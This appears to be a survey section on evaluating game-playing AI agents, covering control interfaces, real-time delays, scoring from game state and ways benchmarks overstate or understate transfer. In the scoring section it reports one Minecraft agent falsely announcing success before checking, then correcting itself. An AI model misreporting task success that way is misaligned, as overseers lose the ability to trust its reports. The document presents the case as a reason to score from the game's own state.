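A verifier that requires a program to reproduce recorded play exactly works only in a deterministic environment. Suppose a lever opens a gate 70% of the time. A program with the correct rule would still mispredict many of the recorded pulls, and the verifier would reject it. The agent would instead need to judge how likely the recording was under the rule. Exact matching would also fail in a game like Cyberpunk 2077, where no short program could redraw every frame. The agent would have to decide which parts of the scene its model should predict.

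The whole board is usually visible, so an agent rarely has to remember something it can no longer see. Most human attempts lasted less than ten minutes, and the agent can think between moves with no time limit. These conditions would seldom expose Lumine 2's weaknesses, such as searching the same building twice.

An agent that ruins its position can also restart the level, losing only the actions it has already taken and one more for the restart. That makes it reasonable to press every key and see what happens, which is how people begin these games too. An agent controlling a robot or someone's bank account would need to learn the rules with far fewer experiments and recognise in advance which ones it could not undo.

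## How controls, time limits and test design affect the results

An agent that has worked out the rules of a new game still has to find the relevant objects on the screen, press the right keys, and do so before the situation changes. The small turn-based games in ARC-AGI-3 make all of this fairly easy. In a commercial game, an agent can fail at any one of these.

Luo and colleagues suggest that some of these abilities transfer more easily than others. A network may recognise a tree in an unfamiliar art style but struggle to switch from separate left and right buttons to a mouse that turns the camera. An instruction such as "gather wood" applies to any game with trees, but the agent still has to learn how chopping works in each new game.

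### Raw keys and ready-made commands

Most of the generalist agents described earlier use native control (a keyboard and mouse, or a gamepad). *Game-TARS* (2025) favours this because it lets recordings from many games train one policy. A semantic interface instead offers commands that name actions in the game, such as "craft a pickaxe". It may also report the inventory, list the legal actions or find a route.

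Replacing raw keys with named actions makes little difference by itself. In their browser benchmark GameWorld, Ouyang and colleagues tested five models with raw keyboard and mouse control, and again with named actions such as "jump", which software turned into fixed inputs. No model's average progress differed by more than two percentage points between the two. The benchmark allowed one command per step and forbade commands that bundled several decisions, so the models still had to make almost all the decisions themselves when using named actions.

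Commands that each complete more of the task can help much more. Luo and colleagues describe an experiment by Cupiał and colleagues in the dungeon game NetHack, in which giving a model a library of coded skills nearly tripled its zero-shot progress and cut the computing cost of each episode by 86%.

### What the interface supplied in Minecraft

In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) put four agents in a newly generated world and told them to defeat the Ender Dragon, which took the team 27 hours and 14 minutes. The agents played by writing 2,783 short programs for Mineflayer, an open-source library that controls a Minecraft character, and reading the text that came back, without ever seeing the screen or pressing a key. One program might make a character walk to a set of coordinates and mine all the iron ore within 16 blocks.

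| What a player at the keyboard has to do | What Mineflayer and its route-finding plugin supplied |
|---|---|
| Recognise blocks and creatures on the screen | Their exact types and positions, even for blocks behind solid rock |
| Find a way around obstacles | A planned route |
| Aim at a block and hold the button to dig | A command to dig it |
| Work through the inventory and crafting menus | A list of items and a command to craft |
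| Guess what the dragon is about to do | The number of its current behaviour phase |

The library did not supply a plan, so the agents divided up the work, decided what to collect and in what order, and wrote all the programs themselves. For example, one agent had to find the underground stronghold. Eyes of Ender fly towards it when thrown, so the agent threw two from different places. Its program recorded each one's position every 50 milliseconds and calculated where the two paths would cross. That point was 43 metres from the room they needed. A person could use the same method but would have to judge the direction of flight by sight.

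Programs also let the characters keep acting as the world ran. The median program ran for 33.5 seconds, and one background routine kept a character afloat in water. But each character had a program running only about 40% of the time, because the agents spent the rest reading results, thinking and writing. Monsters caused most of the characters' 605 deaths.

The run is good evidence that a general-purpose model can pursue one goal for more than a day and recover from hundreds of failures. It provides little evidence about unfamiliar games, because Gemini 4 Argon had learned a great deal about both Minecraft and Mineflayer from its training data. Faldor and colleagues point this out, and add that playing from the screen with a keyboard and mouse remains much harder. They describe only one run, on Easy difficulty, which is not enough to estimate how often the team would succeed.

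### When the game keeps running

Many tests pause the game while a model thinks. If the game keeps running, a good decision can arrive too late. Suppose the agent observes the game at time $t^o$ and its action takes effect at time $t^a$. Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Wait*, call the difference the action age:

$$A = t^a - t^o.$$

In one game of Snake, the model chose to turn left, which was safe on the board it saw. But it took 824 milliseconds to answer, and the snake moved every 667 milliseconds. The snake had already moved down one square when the turn took effect, so it hit a fatal object.

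Pan and colleagues built RealtimeBench, which covers six types of game, including Snake, Tetris and a Mario game. It describes the situation in text, so the model doesn't have to interpret images. They compared GPT-6.1 Sol, which took about 19 seconds per response, with Jev, a model that chooses from a list of actions in about half a second. With the games paused, GPT-6.1 Sol did better in five of the six types. With the games running, it averaged 1.51 out of 100, against 13.51 for Jev. Speed alone was not enough for a high score, though, since the best of the 13 models tested averaged only 16.62.

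Three other comparisons show how much pausing can matter. Luo and colleagues report results on four public benchmarks for Gamer, a game-playing model with 8 billion parameters. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which is a separate benchmark despite its name, gave models screenshots of 50 games and web tasks. *ZETA* (2026) divides ten missions of Grand Theft Auto V into 47 parts.

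| Test | Model | Game paused | Game running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four benchmarks, average score | GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.1 | 17.6 |
| Four benchmarks, average score | Gamer, before its later training stages | 33.9 | 29.5 |
| Tang and colleagues, tasks completed | Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 14% |
| Tang and colleagues, tasks completed | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 70% | 24% |
| *ZETA*, mission parts completed | GPT-6.2 Sol | 74.5% | 36.2% |

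GPT-5.6 Sol outscored Gamer when the games were paused, but Gamer scored higher when they kept running. The change lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 34.5 points and Gamer's by only 4.4.

More reasoning can lower an agent's success rate when the environment isn't paused. In Tang and colleagues' tests, raising GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning effort from low to high increased its success rate from 42% to 58% with the environment paused, but cut it from 16% to 8% with the environment running.

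Some of the delay comes from the servers rather than the model. To remove the effect of server speed, Tang and colleagues also advanced the game by one second for every 64 tokens a model generated. At high effort, Claude Opus 5 then completed 30% of tasks. That is twice its score in real time but less than half its score with the game paused, so slow servers explain only part of the drop.

People completed 72.0% of Tang and colleagues' games, compared with 31.7% for the best model. They also acted faster, every 0.87 seconds on average, while the models took between 2.9 and 11.1 seconds. But on the web tasks, people managed 7.3% and GPT-6 Astra 52.2%.

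A slow model can partly make up for its delay by writing a fast program. *Gym-Anything-RT* (2026) tested OpenAI's Astra on 100 real-time minigames. Astra's pass rate rose from 9.0% to 31.0% once it could run code. In a game with a rotating on-screen keyboard, its script found the moving keys and clicked them within 200 milliseconds. *AutoPILOT* (2026) builds a harness in which a general-purpose model writes control programs during play.

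Pan and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol study Jev's failures between attempts, test corrections in paused games and write instructions for Jev. After two rounds, Jev's live score rose from 13.51 to 24.19. The instructions were specific to each type of game, so the improvement came from practice in those games and is not evidence of transfer to new ones.

### Scoring from the game's own state

An agent's own report of success is not a reliable basis for a score. One of the Minecraft agents wrongly announced success because its program printed the message without checking whether it was true. The agent corrected itself two minutes later. Faldor and colleagues used the server's log to confirm the final win.

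GameWorld applies the same principle to 34 games. Its software reads variables such as coins, lives and position directly from each game, so the score does not depend on another model's opinion of a video. If a task starts at score $b$, has a target of $\tau$, and the agent's best score during the run is $q_{\max}$, then

$$\text{progress} = \min\left(1,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{q_{\max} - b}{\tau - b}\right)\right).$$

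Suppose the task is to collect 20 coins. An agent collects 12, loses its last life, starts again and collects 5 before using up its 100 actions. The task counts as a failure, and the agent's progress is 60% because its best score was 12. Using the best score means that an early death doesn't erase a good run, but progress then doesn't show how well the agent played the rest of the time.

The best model in the original tests averaged 41.9% progress and completed 21.2% of tasks. A student who was new to the games averaged 64.1% progress and completed 55.3% of tasks. Because the student's scores come from one person, they give only a rough idea of how beginners do.

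Even with exact scoring, some comparisons are invalid. Qwen3-VL-235B, controlling the keyboard and mouse, made 31.4% progress in paused games and 33.2% in running ones. Each run allowed 100 actions, and a running game continues between actions, so the model had more playing time in the running games. The higher score therefore doesn't show that time pressure helped, and Ouyang and colleagues warn against comparing the two scores.

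### How a test can overstate transfer

Held-out test cases may be close to the training ones. Gamer's developers trained it extensively on Honkai: Star Rail but held out two of the game's side quests. Further training raised its success rate on milestones from 34.4% to 80.0% in one quest and from 47.9% to 83.6% in the other. Luo and colleagues count this as generalisation to new tasks in a familiar game, which is fair, but it is a much smaller step than generalising to a new game.

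A base model's training text may also have covered the held-out game, as the text for Lumine 2's base model probably did. Testing on a game released after the text was collected, or changing some of the game's rules, gives better evidence that the agent worked out the rules itself.

Some agents get information about a new game before they are tested on it. REGENT, for example, looks up recorded examples of play from that game, and Code World Models starts with written rules and some recorded play. Both are reasonable ways to adapt, but their scores are not comparable with those of an agent that starts without this information.

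Reporting the best of several attempts raises the score too. The agent in *ZETA* completed 66.0% of the mission parts, or 80.9% when it had five attempts at each. Someone who depends on the agent may care more about whether it succeeds every time. In Tang and colleagues' live tests, the best average success rate was 44%, and the best rate of success in all three attempts was 36%. If a model had a 44% chance on every task, it would succeed three times in a row on only about 9% of them. The models evidently succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others, which the average doesn't show.

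A relative gain, such as Magne and colleagues' figure of up to 52%, can hide a low score. A large absolute gain can also mislead if it rests on a few tasks. In *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (2026), reinforcement learning raised a small model's progress in simulation games from 2.3% to 26.5%, but there were only three such tasks, and the uncertainty range for the higher figure runs from 0% to 50%.

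Comparisons with people, such as the one on PlayerBench, can also mislead if the game waits only for the model.

### How a test can understate transfer

A task that nobody can complete lowers every agent's score. A task may be impossible because the goal can't be reached within the step limit, as in the harder GeoDash and Doodle Jump tasks, or because the software fails. *Gym-Anything-RT* guards against this by generating a working solution along with each minigame.

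Time limits can hide the ability to do a task. People failed more than nine in ten of Tang and colleagues' web tasks, though they surely know how to book a cinema seat. Tang and colleagues suggest that people needed more time to read the unfamiliar rules. The models received only one screenshot per second, so they could miss anything that appeared and vanished between screenshots.

A harness that discards an agent's memory can make the agent look as though it never understood the game, as happened to GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3. But more memory does not always help. When Ouyang and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-235B the current screen plus its last two rounds of play, its progress rose from 30.0% to 30.6% with named actions but fell from 30.3% to 28.7% with raw controls. A list of past clicks may be harder to interpret than named actions, but these differences are small given that repeated runs of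 the whole benchmark typically varied by about half a point to a point. The extra history also raised the time per step with raw controls from 7.2 to 12.8 seconds, which would matter in a game that keeps running while the model thinks.

An unfamiliar control format can also hide an agent's understanding. In GameWorld, a model that writes in ordinary prose that it should dodge left makes no move, because the software acts only on correctly formatted commands. This was a minor problem for most models, but 8.3% of GLM-4.6V's proposed actions were invalid. Letting agents briefly practise the controls in a different game would help to separate this problem from a failure to understand the new game.

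### What a claim of transfer should report

Suppose a developer tests an agent on an invented survival game called Frostholm and announces that the agent "generalises to unseen games, with a 50% improvement".

| Fact to report | The invented result |
|---|---|
| What the developer held out | All of Frostholm, but 6 of the 40 training games are survival games |
| What the base model may have read | Frostholm came out two years before the model's training text was collected |
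| Help before the test | Fine-tuning on 20 hours of recordings |
| Screen and controls | Screenshots, plus a command that walks to any named object |
| Memory | The last five minutes of play |
| Clock | The game pauses while the agent thinks |
| Scoring | Share of 30 tasks completed, read from the game's state and averaged over 10 runs |
| Score after fine-tuning | 18%, against 12% for the same network trained only on the Frostholm recordings |
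| Score before fine-tuning | 3%, against 2% for random play |
| Human comparison | First-time players complete 45% in real time |
| Check on the tasks | People have completed 28 of the 30 |

The 50% improvement is a rise from 12% to 18%. Before fine-tuning, the agent did barely better than random play, so the test gives almost no evidence that it could play Frostholm zero-shot. The test does suggest that the earlier training made 20 hours of recordings more useful, perhaps mainly because of the six survival games. Leaving out the two tasks that nobody has completed would raise the agent's score only to about 19%. The comparison with people is not very informative, because the agent had a walking command and unlimited time to think. To test whether it could play as a person does, the developer would have to remove that command and let the game run while the agent thinks.
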